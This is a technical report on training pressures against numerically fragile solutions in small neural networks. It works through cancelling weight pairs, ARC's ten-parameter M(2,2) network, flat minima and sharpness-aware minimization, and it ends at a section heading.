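# Noise injection, weight decay and quantization as pressures against numerically fragile network solutions

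## Numerically fragile solutions in small networks

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a factor called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The units' outputs are called activations. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The two fixed functions that matter here are ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to a value between -1 and +1. A tanh unit is saturated when its input is so large, whether positive or negative, that its output stays close to +1 or -1 and barely changes when the input does.

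Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same answers, and the loss alone does little to separate them. Some of these solutions are fragile, meaning that they depend on exact numerical values and stop behaving correctly when weights or activations change slightly. Fragility matters to engineers who want to run a network on cheap hardware with coarse arithmetic. It also matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks reach their answers, because a description that rounds a fragile network's numbers may describe a network that does not work.

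### Three forms of fragility

Cancellation occurs when two or more large terms nearly sum to zero, leaving a small difference as the result. For example, subtracting 1,000.0 from 1,000.4 gives 0.4, but an error of 0.1% in the larger term changes the result by about 1.0, two and a half times its correct value. The terms only need to be large relative to their difference, so subtracting 0.10000 from 0.10004 is equally sensitive to relative error.

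A network can also store information in the low digits of a number. The value 0.73 can store two digits, a 7 and a 3, and an error of 0.02 changes the 3 but not the 7. Each additional decimal digit requires ten times the precision. Trained networks pack numbers this way. In the 422-parameter network described in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, weights that double from one bit to the next combine the bits of two binary numbers into a single analogue value.

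Extreme magnitude means that a few weights or activations are far larger than the rest. They usually do harm by making the shared scale too coarse for the smaller values. For example, if a number format has 256 evenly spaced levels between -1,000 and +1,000, the levels are about 8 apart, and a weight of 1 rounds to zero.

These forms can occur separately. A weight of 0.1234567 is small, yet a network's output may depend on all seven of its digits. A weight of 10 that feeds an input of 1 into a tanh unit is larger, but its exact value hardly matters, because the unit's output is within a millionth of 1 whether the weight is 8, 10 or 12. A method that only shrinks weights could therefore leave the first weight alone and shrink the second, which was already harmless.

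Nor does fragility imply obscurity. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, an account of a puzzle from the trading firm, describes how a solver found an equality test in the last layers of a network. For each of 16 input bytes v and a stored reference byte x, those layers compute

```
ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)
```

This expression equals 1 when v = x and 0 for every other whole number. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if every byte matches. The design is easy to follow once seen, but it relies on large terms cancelling exactly. If v exceeds x by 200, for example, the three terms are 199, -400 and 201, which sum to 0. If the middle weight drifts by one per cent, from -2 to -1.98, the sum becomes 4, which is more than the 1 that a true match contributes. The final unit's output is then positive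 even when one byte is wrong and the other fifteen are right.

### A ten-parameter network that relies on cancellation

That test breaks abruptly, but a trained network small enough to work through completely shows a milder kind of cancellation. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks intended as test cases for interpretability. The smallest example it works through is M(2,2), which has ten parameters. Its task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of two, which is the smaller number.

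M(2,2) is a recurrent network: it reads its inputs one at a time and applies the same weights at each step, while two hidden units carry a state forward. With inputs x₀ and x₁, the equations are

```
h₀     = (0, 0)
hₜ₊₁   = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)     for t = 0, 1
logits = W_oh h₂
```

The logits are two scores, one for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the higher score. W_hi has two weights, and W_hh and W_oh have four each.

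ReLU has a property that makes the analysis easier. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can scale up the weights into a unit, scale down the weights out of it, and leave the function of the whole network unchanged. ARC rescales M(2,2) in this way until the input weights are exactly +1 and -1. The other weights then fall into a pattern:

```
W_hi = ( +1 )    W_hh = ( −p    q )    W_oh = ( +   − )
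       ( −1 )           (  r   −s )           ( −   + )

with 0 < p, s ≤ 1 and q, r ≥ 1
```

Take a positive x₀. After the first step the first unit holds x₀ and the second holds zero. After the second step the first unit holds ReLU(x₁ - p·x₀) and the second holds ReLU(r·x₀ - x₁). Write Δ for the second logit minus the first. The output weights turn the two units into Δ = B·(second unit) - A·(first unit), where A and B are positive sums of output weights. If the two inputs lie far apart, only one unit is active and Δ has the right sign whatever the exact weights are. If x₁ lies between p·x₀ and r·x₀, both units are active, and

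```
Δ = (A·p + B·r)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁
```

A perfect network would switch its answer exactly where x₀ = x₁. This requires the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ to be equal, which means that B·(r - 1) = A·(1 - p), so that one unit's overshoot cancels the other's undershoot. When x₀ is negative, the corresponding condition is A·(q - 1) = B·(1 - s). The sign pattern does not guarantee either equality. ARC found that in the trained network the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048) in both regions.

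The error rate follows from this by geometry. Plot x₀ and x₁ as the two axes of a plane. The correct boundary between the two answers is the diagonal with slope 1. The network's boundary has slope 1 + ε, where ε is the relative mismatch between the coefficients, and two lines with slopes that close together meet at an angle of about ε/2 radians. The network errs only on inputs that fall between the lines. There are two such wedges, one on each side of the origin, with a combined angle of about ε. ARC tests the network on inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, which is equally dense in every direction, so the share of inputs in the wedges is their angle divided by the full circle:

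```
error rate ≈ ε / (2π)
```

With ε = 1/2,048, this comes to about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The same formula gives the damage from a coarser match.

| Mismatch between the coefficients | Error rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 2,048 | 0.008% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1% | 0.16% | 1 in 630 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1 in 63 |

(At 10% the small-angle approximation starts to show. The exact figure lies between 1.5% and 1.7%, depending on the direction of the mismatch.)

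The cancellation in M(2,2) fails gradually. A mismatch two hundred times as large as the trained one still leaves more than 98% of the answers correct, because the fine balance only matters for inputs that nearly tie. In the byte test, the large terms should cancel for most non-matching inputs, so a small error in a weight harms the output for almost every input. Both solutions can fairly be called fragile, but any pressure that acts through the loss will act much more strongly on the byte test solution than on M(2,2).

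The fine balance makes the network harder to explain. ARC measures this difficulty with the method in its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which adds up, in bits, the coincidences within an explanation and those that remain unexplained. A coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ counts as k bits. In one worked example, a logic circuit with eight inputs outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, and that the last gate is an OR, reduces the total to 23 bits, the amount needed to check that the gates do pair up.

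For M(2,2) the total is about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights exceeds 1 in magnitude, takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions where only one unit is active takes another 4. The two near-equalities take 11 each, so the cancellation accounts for more than half of the total. ARC still regards the network as fully understood, arguing that training plausibly had to apply about 40 bits of optimization to select these weights. That seems reasonable, though it means accepting "these two quantities happen to match" as part of the explanation.

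### The exact version next door

The analysis also led ARC to a version that makes no errors at all. It uses only the weights +1 and -1:

```
W_hi = ( +1 )    W_hh = ( −1  +1 )    W_oh = ( +1  −1 )
       ( −1 )           ( +1  −1 )           ( −1  +1 )
```

For the inputs 3 and 5, the state is (3, 0) after the first step and (2, 0) after the second. The logits are 2 and -2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. In general, the two units end up with ReLU(x₁ - x₀) and ReLU(x₀ - x₁), and Δ is 2(x₀ - x₁). When p, q, r and s all equal 1, both sides of each balance condition are zero, so no further tuning is needed.

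No region of bad performance separates the trained network's fine-tuned solution from this simple one. Moving the four recurrent weights in a straight line towards ±1, with the trained output weights fixed, shrinks each overshoot and undershoot in proportion to the remaining distance. The mismatch therefore shrinks in the same proportion, and the error rate falls steadily to zero. This is the favourable case for any training pressure against fragility, because a slight push in the right direction could replace an accidental balance with a structural one without reducing accuracy.

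The simple network is still vulnerable to noise. Changing one of its recurrent weights by 1% tilts its boundary by a comparable amount and causes errors. It does tolerate any change to the output weights that preserves their signs, which the trained network does not, and it needs only one bit for each weight. Its advantage is mostly that it takes less information to specify, and only partly that it tolerates more disturbance.

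The other complication is that the loss can favor the trained solution. ARC trained its networks on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one widens, even after the answer is right. When A and B are equal, the overlap between the two units in the trained form makes Δ near a tie twice as large as it would be with ±1 recurrent weights and the same output weights. The trained form can therefore have a better loss but slightly worse accuracy. ARC also applied a small amount of weight decay, which shrinks weights, and the cancellation survived. This was one network at one mild setting, so it is little evidence about stronger decay, but it shows that not every amount of weight decay removes the cancellation.

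M(4,3), a larger network in the same family, suggests the same conclusion as M(2,2), but less certainly. It has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Researchers used their analysis of it to build a network by hand that reaches 99.99%. This does not establish whether a smooth path connects the two networks, a question that took explicit algebra to answer for M(2,2).

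### Four pressures and three tests of readability

Four changes to training might push a network away from fragile solutions. Weight noise randomly perturbs the weights during training. According to lecture slides from San Diego State University, this steers the network towards flat valleys of the loss, or flat minima, which *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) linked to simple networks. Activation noise perturbs the values that units compute or receive. According to slides from the University of Toronto, this helps because a network needs very precise computations to overfit, that is, to fit the accidents of its training examples. Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero. Under plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding a penalty on their squared size to the loss, one of the parameter penalties described in Ghodsi's *Deep Learning*. Low-precision training rounds (quantizes)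 weights or activations to a small set of permitted values, so the network has to reach its answers with the rounded numbers.

Noise injection, weight decay and quantization act on a network's numbers and affect its clarity only indirectly, if at all. Whether a network that still works under them is readable, meaning that a person can give a correct account of it, depends on the test used.

One criterion is whether someone can extract an equivalent program. M(2,2) nearly meets it, since "give the position of the smaller number" matches it on all but 1 input in 13,000, but a fully equivalent program would also have to reproduce its output on the inputs where the two differ. The byte test in the puzzle fully meets the criterion, even though it is delicate.

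Another question is whether few rival explanations fit the network. Two people may propose different mechanisms that both reproduce the same network's outputs, and then neither has grounds to call theirs the account of how the network works. Small size helps, but the benefit fades quickly as networks grow. ARC explained M(2,2) by checking its linear regions more or less one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A 432-parameter network from the same collection has only been partly explained so far.

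The last test is whether each unit has a single meaning. In the hand-built network, the first unit ends up holding the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀, and the second holds the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁. In the trained network, when x₀ is positive, the first unit ends up holding the amount by which x₁ exceeds p·x₀, which has no obvious meaning until it is combined with the other unit. Even the hand-built network passes only with a qualification, because one step earlier the same two units hold the positive and negative parts of x₀, so a reader has to know the step as well as the unit.

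## One pair of cancelling weights under each pressure

In M(2,2), ten weights move at once during training, so it is hard to tell what any one pressure does to the balance between them. A model with only two weights makes the differences plain:

```
y = w₁·x − w₂·x        target: y = x
```

Every pair with w₁ - w₂ = 1 gives zero loss, so we can set w₁ = K + 1 and w₂ = K for any K. With K = 0, the weights are 1 and 0, and only the first contributes to the output. With K = 100, they are 101 and 100, and the output is the small difference between two large terms. The figures for this pair are this report's own calculations from the definitions, not measurements of a trained network.

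### Fixed and proportional noise on the weights

*Regularizing Recurrent Networks* (2014) gives the usual definitions of weight noise. Additive noise replaces a weight w with w + δ, where δ is a random number drawn independently for each weight, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Multiplicative noise replaces w with w + w·δ, so larger weights receive larger disturbances.

Additive noise changes the output by (δ₁ - δ₂)·x, which has variance 2s²x² regardless of K. With s = 0.01, the typical error is 0.014x, whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Cancellation magnifies relative errors, but a disturbance of 0.01 to a weight of 100 is a relative error of only one part in 10,000.

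Multiplicative noise gives a very different result:

```
variance of the error = s²·((K + 1)² + K²)·x²
```

With 1% noise, the output's standard deviation is 0.01x at K = 0, 0.15x at K = 10 and 1.42x at K = 100. At K = 100 this is larger than the signal, and if the noise is Gaussian, the output has the wrong sign in about 24% of draws.

One can also average the squared error over the noise for any two weights, whether or not they solve the task:

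```
average squared error = [ (w₁ − w₂ − 1)² + s²·(w₁² + w₂²) ] · mean(x²)
```

The second term penalizes the squared weights, as weight decay does. *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning* (Sum, 2007) derives the general version for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. The penalty on each squared weight is proportional to the mean square of the function it multiplies, so a weight is penalized only slightly if its function is usually near zero. In the pair, both weights multiply x, so the penalty reduces to ordinary weight decay. *On Objective Function, Regularizer, and Prediction Error of a Learning Algorithm* (Sum, Leung and Ho, 2009) reaches much the same result for another simple type of network, under conditions it describes as mild.

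### When training ignores the noise

This average measures how well a noisy network performs, but training with noise does not necessarily minimise it. *Regularizing Recurrent Networks* describes a procedure that keeps the original weights and adds noise only when calculating the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. For the pair, if e is the error of the noisy output, the gradient of half the squared error is e·x for w₁ and -e·x for w₂. Each step therefore raises one weight by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so w₁ + w₂ never changes. A pair that starts at 101 and 100 keeps a sum of 201, no matter how strong the noise is or how long training lasts.

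The outcome changes if the gradient calculation also accounts for the noise growing with the weight. Each gradient then gains a factor of 1 + δ, and averaging over the noise leaves an extra term s²x²·w for each weight. This term is weight decay, and it pushes K down. Two programs that both "train with 1% multiplicative noise" can therefore have completely different effects on the cancellation.

Published analyses support this distinction. *Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms* analyzes radial basis function networks, which add up bump-shaped functions of the input. It finds that the training objective is still the plain mean squared error when either kind of weight noise is injected, and concludes that the noise cannot make these networks more fault tolerant. In *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative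 weight noise*, Han, Feng and colleagues propose a different algorithm because of this limitation.

*Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) reports that, in networks with trained hidden layers, additive noise leads training to minimise the error of the noisy network, but multiplicative noise leads it to minimise a different objective. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) discuss dropout, a form of multiplicative noise that switches units off at random. In linear regression, its average effect is a weighted penalty on squared weights, but they point to experiments in which noise in the individual training steps has a further effect that the average does not capture.

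### Weight decay and the unused direction

Weight decay penalises (K + 1)² + K². This is 20,201 at K = 100 and 1 at K = 0, but the minimum is 1/2, at K = -1/2. The weights are then 1/2 and -1/2, and the output is x/2 + x/2. The two terms now add instead of cancelling, but this is not the simplest network, because decay has split the output between two weights when one would be enough.

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explain how decay shrinks the combinations of weights that the training data leave undetermined. In the pair, the data determine w₁ - w₂ but not w₁ + w₂. Without decay, an undetermined combination keeps its initial value. With decay of strength λ, it shrinks as e^(-λt), where t is training time. Because no gradient from the data opposes the shrinkage, even a tiny λ eventually removes the combination.

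Weight decay can take a long time to remove the cancellation. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, decay multiplies each weight by 1 - ηλ at every step. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that factor is 0.99999, and w₁ + w₂ takes about 530,000 steps to fall from 201 to 1. A shorter run would leave much of the cancellation in place, even though the solution that decay favours has none.

The pair is also unusually easy for decay to shrink because its two inputs are identical. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes two side-by-side thermometers whose readings differ only by small independent errors. A model that predicts temperature from both could use the weights 1 and 1. Fitted to a small sample without decay, it may instead learn 501 and -499, because the tiny difference between the readings happens to correlate with the noise in the training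 labels. The squared weights sum to 2 for the first solution and 500,002 for the second, so decay strongly favours the first.

Weight decay multiplies the part of the weights that acts on the difference between the two readings by μ/(μ + λ), where μ measures how much that difference varies across the training inputs and λ is the strength of the decay. If the readings are identical, μ is zero and decay removes this part entirely. If they are nearly identical, μ is small but above zero, so some of it remains. For example, a factor of 0.01 would turn weights of 501 and -499 into roughly 6 and -4, a much milder cancellation.

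### Cancellation that does useful work

In the thermometer example the large weights only fit noise. Trained networks can also grow cancelling pairs that lower the loss for good reason. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained small networks on regression tasks from ordinary random starting points. In a substantial share of runs, the input weights of two hidden units drew together while their output weights grew towards plus and minus infinity. Write the two sets of input weights as w + εΔ and w - εΔ, where Δ is a fixed direction and ε is half the distance between them. The cancelling part of the output is

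```
(a / 2ε) · [ σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x) ]
```

where σ is the units' fixed function and a is a constant. This is the textbook way to estimate a slope: take two nearby heights, subtract them and divide by the gap. As ε shrinks, the estimate approaches a·(Δ·x)·σ′(w·x), in which the slope σ′ acts as a gate on a linear function of the input. The pair can therefore compute something that neither unit could compute alone, and a smaller ε makes the result more accurate at the price of larger weights.

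Decay does not remove such a pair. Martinelli and colleagues argue that regularization stops the output weights from growing once the penalty outweighs the remaining gain, and that the network still computes an approximate version of the gated function. Their formulas allow a rough estimate of where the growth stops. The excess loss shrinks as ε², while the penalty on the output weights grows as λ/ε². If everything else stays fixed, the two balance when ε is proportional to the fourth root of λ, so halving the output weights would take sixteen times as much decay. By contrast, any amount of decay eventually removes a useless cancellation.

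### Rounding

Rounding is deterministic, so whether it preserves the difference between two weights depends on where they fall on the grid. A common symmetric 8-bit scheme sets the largest weight to 127 steps and rounds every other weight to a whole number of steps. With weights of 101 and 100, one step is 101/127, or about 0.795. The larger weight is exactly 127 steps and the smaller one rounds to 126, so the output is about 0.80x. A 4-bit version has only 7 steps on each side of zero, so both weights round to 7 steps and the output is zero for every input.

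| K | Weights | 8-bit output | 4-bit output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | x | x |
| 10 | 11 and 10 | 1.04x | 1.57x |
| 100 | 101 and 100 | 0.80x | 0 |
| 300 | 301 and 300 | 0 | 0 |

Standard floating-point arithmetic subtracts two numbers without rounding error if they are within a factor of two of each other, so all the error here comes from rounding the weights before the subtraction.

Sum models low-precision storage as multiplicative noise. This model suits floating-point formats, where the rounding error grows with the number, and roughly suits the scaled grid above, where the step grows with the largest weight. The model fails for a grid with fixed spacing. If the permitted values are the whole numbers, 101 and 100 are both on the grid and the output is exactly x, as it would be for 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 if the grid extended that far. The solution that weight decay favours is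 lost, because its two weights are very slightly smaller in magnitude than 1/2 and both round to zero. The byte test from the Jane Street puzzle also uses whole-number weights, so rounding to this grid does not change it.

### The same pair in two layers

Additive noise was indifferent to K because both weights multiplied the same modest input. In a deeper network, a weight may multiply a large activation instead. Move the factors K + 1 and K into a first layer and do the subtraction in a second:

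```
h₁ = u₁·x      h₂ = u₂·x           u₁ = K + 1,  u₂ = K
y  = v₁·h₁ + v₂·h₂                 v₁ = 1,      v₂ = −1
```

Additive noise on u₁ and u₂ still produces an error with variance 2s²x². On v₁ and v₂ it produces variance s²·((K + 1)² + K²)·x², the same expression that multiplicative noise gave. With K = 100 and s = 0.01, the error's standard deviation is 0.014x from the first layer's noise and 1.42x from the second's, because v₁ and v₂ multiply activations of 101x and 100x. This agrees with a heuristic analysis cited in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025), in which weight noise in multilayer networks restrains the size of the hidden units' outputs. The general formula for small weight noise covers both layers by penalising how steeply the output changes with each weight.

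With additive noise on all four weights, the variance is

```
s²·(u₁² + u₂² + v₁² + v₂²)·x²  +  2s⁴·x²
```

The large term is again a weight-decay penalty. The small term arises when noise in one layer multiplies noise in the other, and it grows with the number of hidden units. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) proposes perturbing one randomly chosen layer at a time, with stronger noise to compensate. For the cancelling pair, this removes the small term exactly and leaves the large one unchanged.

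A second layer also lets the network relieve most of the pressure from decay or additive noise while keeping all of its cancellation, through the same rescaling of hidden units that ARC used to simplify M(2,2). Setting u₁ and v₁ both to about 10.05, u₂ to 10 and v₂ to -10 cuts the sum of squares from 20,203 to 402 and the error from additive noise from 1.42x to 0.20x. The network still subtracts 100x from 101x. Any further relief requires a smaller K, and the sum reaches its minimum of 2 only when K lies between -1 and 0. Rescaling does not help against multiplicative noise, because it leaves relative errors unchanged. With 1% noise on all four weights, the error at K = 100 is about 2x both before and after rescaling.

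Noise of a fixed size on the activations h₁ and h₂ adds an error with variance s²·(v₁² + v₂²). This variance does not depend on K, and a network can reduce it by making u₁ and u₂ larger and v₁ and v₂ smaller.

The table compares the pressures for K = 100, with s = 0.01 wherever there is noise. The two-layer rows use the weights before any rescaling.

| Pressure | What it penalises | Result at K = 100 | K it favours |
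|---|---|---|---|
| Additive weight noise, one layer | Nothing that depends on K | Error 0.014x | None |
| Additive noise on second-layer weights | Size of the activations they multiply | Error 1.42x | -1/2 |
| Multiplicative weight noise, one layer | Reliance on relative precision | Error 1.42x | -1/2 |
| Additive noise on hidden activations | Size of the outgoing weights | Error 0.014 for any x | None |
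| Weight decay, one layer | Size of the weights | Penalty 20,201, against a minimum of 0.5 | -1/2 |
| Rounding on a grid scaled to the largest weight | Reliance on relative precision | Output 0.80x (8-bit) or 0 (4-bit) | Any that lands on the grid, such as 0 or -1/2 |
| Rounding on a fixed grid of step 1 | Off-grid values | Output exactly x | Any whole number |

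## Weight noise and the preference for flat minima

The model had so few weights that the penalties on the cancelling pair could be calculated exactly. For a larger network, the shape of the loss around the current weights gives a good approximation of the penalty as long as the noise is small.

Let θ be the list of all the weights, L(θ) the loss and δ the list of additive noise values, here Gaussian with standard deviation s. Close to θ, the loss is approximately

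```
L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ
```

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and H is the Hessian, a square table of the loss's second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is how fast the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes, so each diagonal entry is the curvature along a single weight.

Averaging over the noise removes g·δ, because δ has mean zero. In the last term, the product of two different weights' noise averages to zero, and each squared noise value averages to s². Only the diagonal of H survives:

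```
average loss ≈ L(θ) + (s²/2)·trace(H)
```

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it also equals the sum of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Additive weight noise therefore penalises total curvature, and a minimum with low curvature in every direction is flat.

For squared error, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, split the Hessian into two parts:

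```
H = mean( ∇f ∇fᵀ ) + mean( (f − y)·∇²f )
```

f is the network's output, y is the target and ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. When the network fits its data perfectly, f - y is zero and the second part vanishes. The trace is then the mean of ‖∇f‖², which measures how steeply the output changes with the weights. For the two-layer cancelling pair, it equals the sum of squared weights found earlier.

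### From flat minima to sharpness-aware minimization

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that training should deliberately look for flat minima. They reasoned that where the loss is flat, coarse values of the weights are good enough, so the network can be described in fewer bits. The idea later became a theory of why large networks generalize (perform well on data outside the training set). By 2017, when Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues published *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, a popular explanation was that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, tends to end in flat minima.

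Foret and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in 2021. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

```
minimise over θ:   max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of  L(θ + ε)
```

Weight noise averages over all directions, while SAM concentrates on the worst one. Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each training step uses a shortcut, which Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*:

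1. Compute the gradient g at θ on a batch of examples.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ′ = θ + ρ·g/‖g‖.
3. Compute a second gradient, g′, at θ′ on the same batch.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary step there using g′, so that θ becomes θ - η·g′.

A SAM step thus needs two gradient calculations instead of one. In a valley where the loss is ½λw² at a distance w from the bottom, the ordinary gradient is λw and the SAM gradient is λ(w + ρ), so SAM adds a push of λρ, which is proportional to the curvature. With many weights, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that a SAM step is, to first order in ρ, a gradient step on L + ρ‖∇L‖. Training can reduce the added term by lowering the loss or by moving to a part of weight space where the valley's walls are less steep.

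### The rescaling objection

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show a problem with flatness. Let the target be ReLU(x), and let the network compute

```
y = v·ReLU(u·x)        with u > 0 and u·v = 1
```

All such pairs of weights compute the same function, but they differ in sharpness. If the mean of ReLU(x)² over the data is 1, the trace of the Hessian is u² + v². The table gives the average rise in the loss (half the squared error) for additive noise with s = 0.01 and for 1% multiplicative noise.

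| u | v | Trace of H | Rise under additive noise | Rise under multiplicative noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

Since u can grow without limit, so can the sharpness, without changing the network's outputs. Dinh and colleagues used this symmetry of ReLU networks to build equivalent models at arbitrarily sharp minima, and concluded that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain generalization. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, a 2018 review, traces the problem to a step in the Bayesian argument for flat minima. That argument uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which stays the same when the parameters are expressed in different units, while flatness can change.

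One reply is to measure each disturbance relative to the weight it disturbs. The curvature along weight w then becomes w² times the diagonal entry of H, and this product is the same in every row of the table. ASAM, a 2021 variant of SAM by Kwon and colleagues, applies this by letting larger weights move further in the uphill step. Scale adjustment handles rescaled units, but it doesn't address the wider objection that an arbitrary reparameterization can also alter the geometry.

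The objection is also weaker against weight noise as a training pressure than against sharpness as a measurement. Additive noise perturbs the actual weights, so if the gradient accounts for the noise, training moves the network towards u = v = 1, the flattest copy. Rescaling cannot lower the curvature below this point, because u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|. This is also why rescaling relieved only part of the pressure on the cancelling pair.

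### Sharpness and performance on new data

Whether flat minima also generalize better is a separate dispute. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) treats the constructed counterexamples to this link as pathological and cites a comparison of more than 40 measures of network complexity in which sharpness measures were among the best predictors of generalization. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that the answer depends on the data and the architecture. Flatness provably implies generalization for some two-layer ReLU networks, but for others, some of the flattest solutions do not generalize. In those cases, SAM-like methods sometimes fail to generalize and sometimes still succeed.

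*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared minima across dataset sizes. Its experiments suggest that networks trained on large datasets reach solutions that are sharp when the loss is measured on a smaller dataset. On its high-dimensional problems, the flat minima it found all performed worse than these sharp ones but better than the worst sharp minima.

Sharpness can still do harm, because a fragile solution loses accuracy under noise however well it performs on new data. But these findings mean that a pressure towards flatness can rule out a better solution as well as a fragile one.

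### Step size as a pressure towards flatness

Gradient descent avoids sharp minima even without added noise if its steps are large enough. Suppose the weights are displaced by a from a minimum, along a direction with curvature λ. The gradient is λa, so after a step of size η the remaining displacement is (1 - ηλ)·a. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further away than it started. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2/η.

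With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, which excludes the second and third rows of the table above. It also excludes the cancelling pair at K = 100, which would need a step size below about 0.005 even after rescaling to a trace of 402 (for inputs with mean square 1). The limit often matters in practice. In a pattern called the edge of stability, the largest eigenvalue of the curvature rises during training until it hovers around 2/η.

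Qiao and colleagues turned this limit on the weights into a limit on the function. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with a single input x between -x_max and x_max, where x_max is at least 1. Such a network draws a line made of straight pieces, and every solution at which gradient descent is stable satisfies

```
∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx  ≤  1/η − 1/2 + x_max·√(2L)
```

Without the factor g(x), the left side would be the sum of the absolute changes in slope where the pieces meet. This factor depends on the data and is usually largest near the middle of the inputs. Mulayoff and colleagues proved the bound in 2021 for networks that fit their data perfectly. For these networks, the right side is 9.5 for a step size of 0.1 and 1.5 for a step size of 0.5, so larger steps force smoother functions.

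This bound avoids the rescaling objection because its left side depends only on the function and the data. The one-unit example suggests why. To change the slope by c at a joint, a network needs one unit with |uv| = c, or several units whose contributions add up to c. With one unit, u² + v² is then at least 2c, whatever the individual values of u and v.

Qiao and colleagues applied the bound to a case with n evenly spaced inputs and purely random labels. A network that passes through every label must have curvature that grows at least as fast as n², so gradient descent cannot settle there unless its step size shrinks roughly as 1/n². Their experiments were consistent with the general picture, as larger steps produced lines with fewer joints. Such lines are also easier to describe in full, but this benefit applies to functions of one input and does not mean that each hidden unit has a clear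 meaning.

The weak point is the edge of the data, where g(x) falls towards zero and the bound hardly restricts the function.

### Large weights on rarely active units

This weakness becomes serious with many inputs. A ReLU unit that is off for a given example contributes nothing to ∇f on that example. If a unit is active on only 1% of the data, it adds about a hundredth as much to the trace as an always-active unit with the same weights and similar activations. Training can therefore satisfy a limit on curvature by making units fire rarely, without shrinking their weights.

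Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, call this neural shattering, because the units' boundaries break the dataset into small pieces. They analyse inputs spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. If a unit's boundary lies at distance t from the centre, its weight in the smoothness bound shrinks in proportion to (1 - t)^(d+2) as t approaches 1. If the same expression held at t = 0.5, the factor would be 0.125 in one dimension and about 0.0002 in ten. A high-dimensional ball also has far more directions in which a unit can cut off a small cap containing only a few examples.

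Their main experiment trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest curvature stayed near 2.2, the stability limit. Units ended up active on at most 10% of the data, while their weights stayed large. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all units remained active and their weights stayed small. Because both settings changed at once, the comparison alone does not show how much of the difference came from weight decay.

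The two differ more clearly in theoretical bounds on the generalization gap, the difference between the error on training data and on new data. For flat solutions, Liang and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound that shrinks as n^(-2/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. Halving this bound takes about 45 times as much data with ten inputs and about 1,400 times as much with twenty. For solutions that minimise a weight-decay objective, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and halving that bound takes 16 times as much data for any number of inputs.

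A preference for flat minima can leave large weights in place if they act only on rare inputs. Weight noise has the same limitation, because its penalty is also averaged over the data. A network could tolerate noise on typical examples and still depend on finely balanced weights for unusual ones.

### How SAM switches units off

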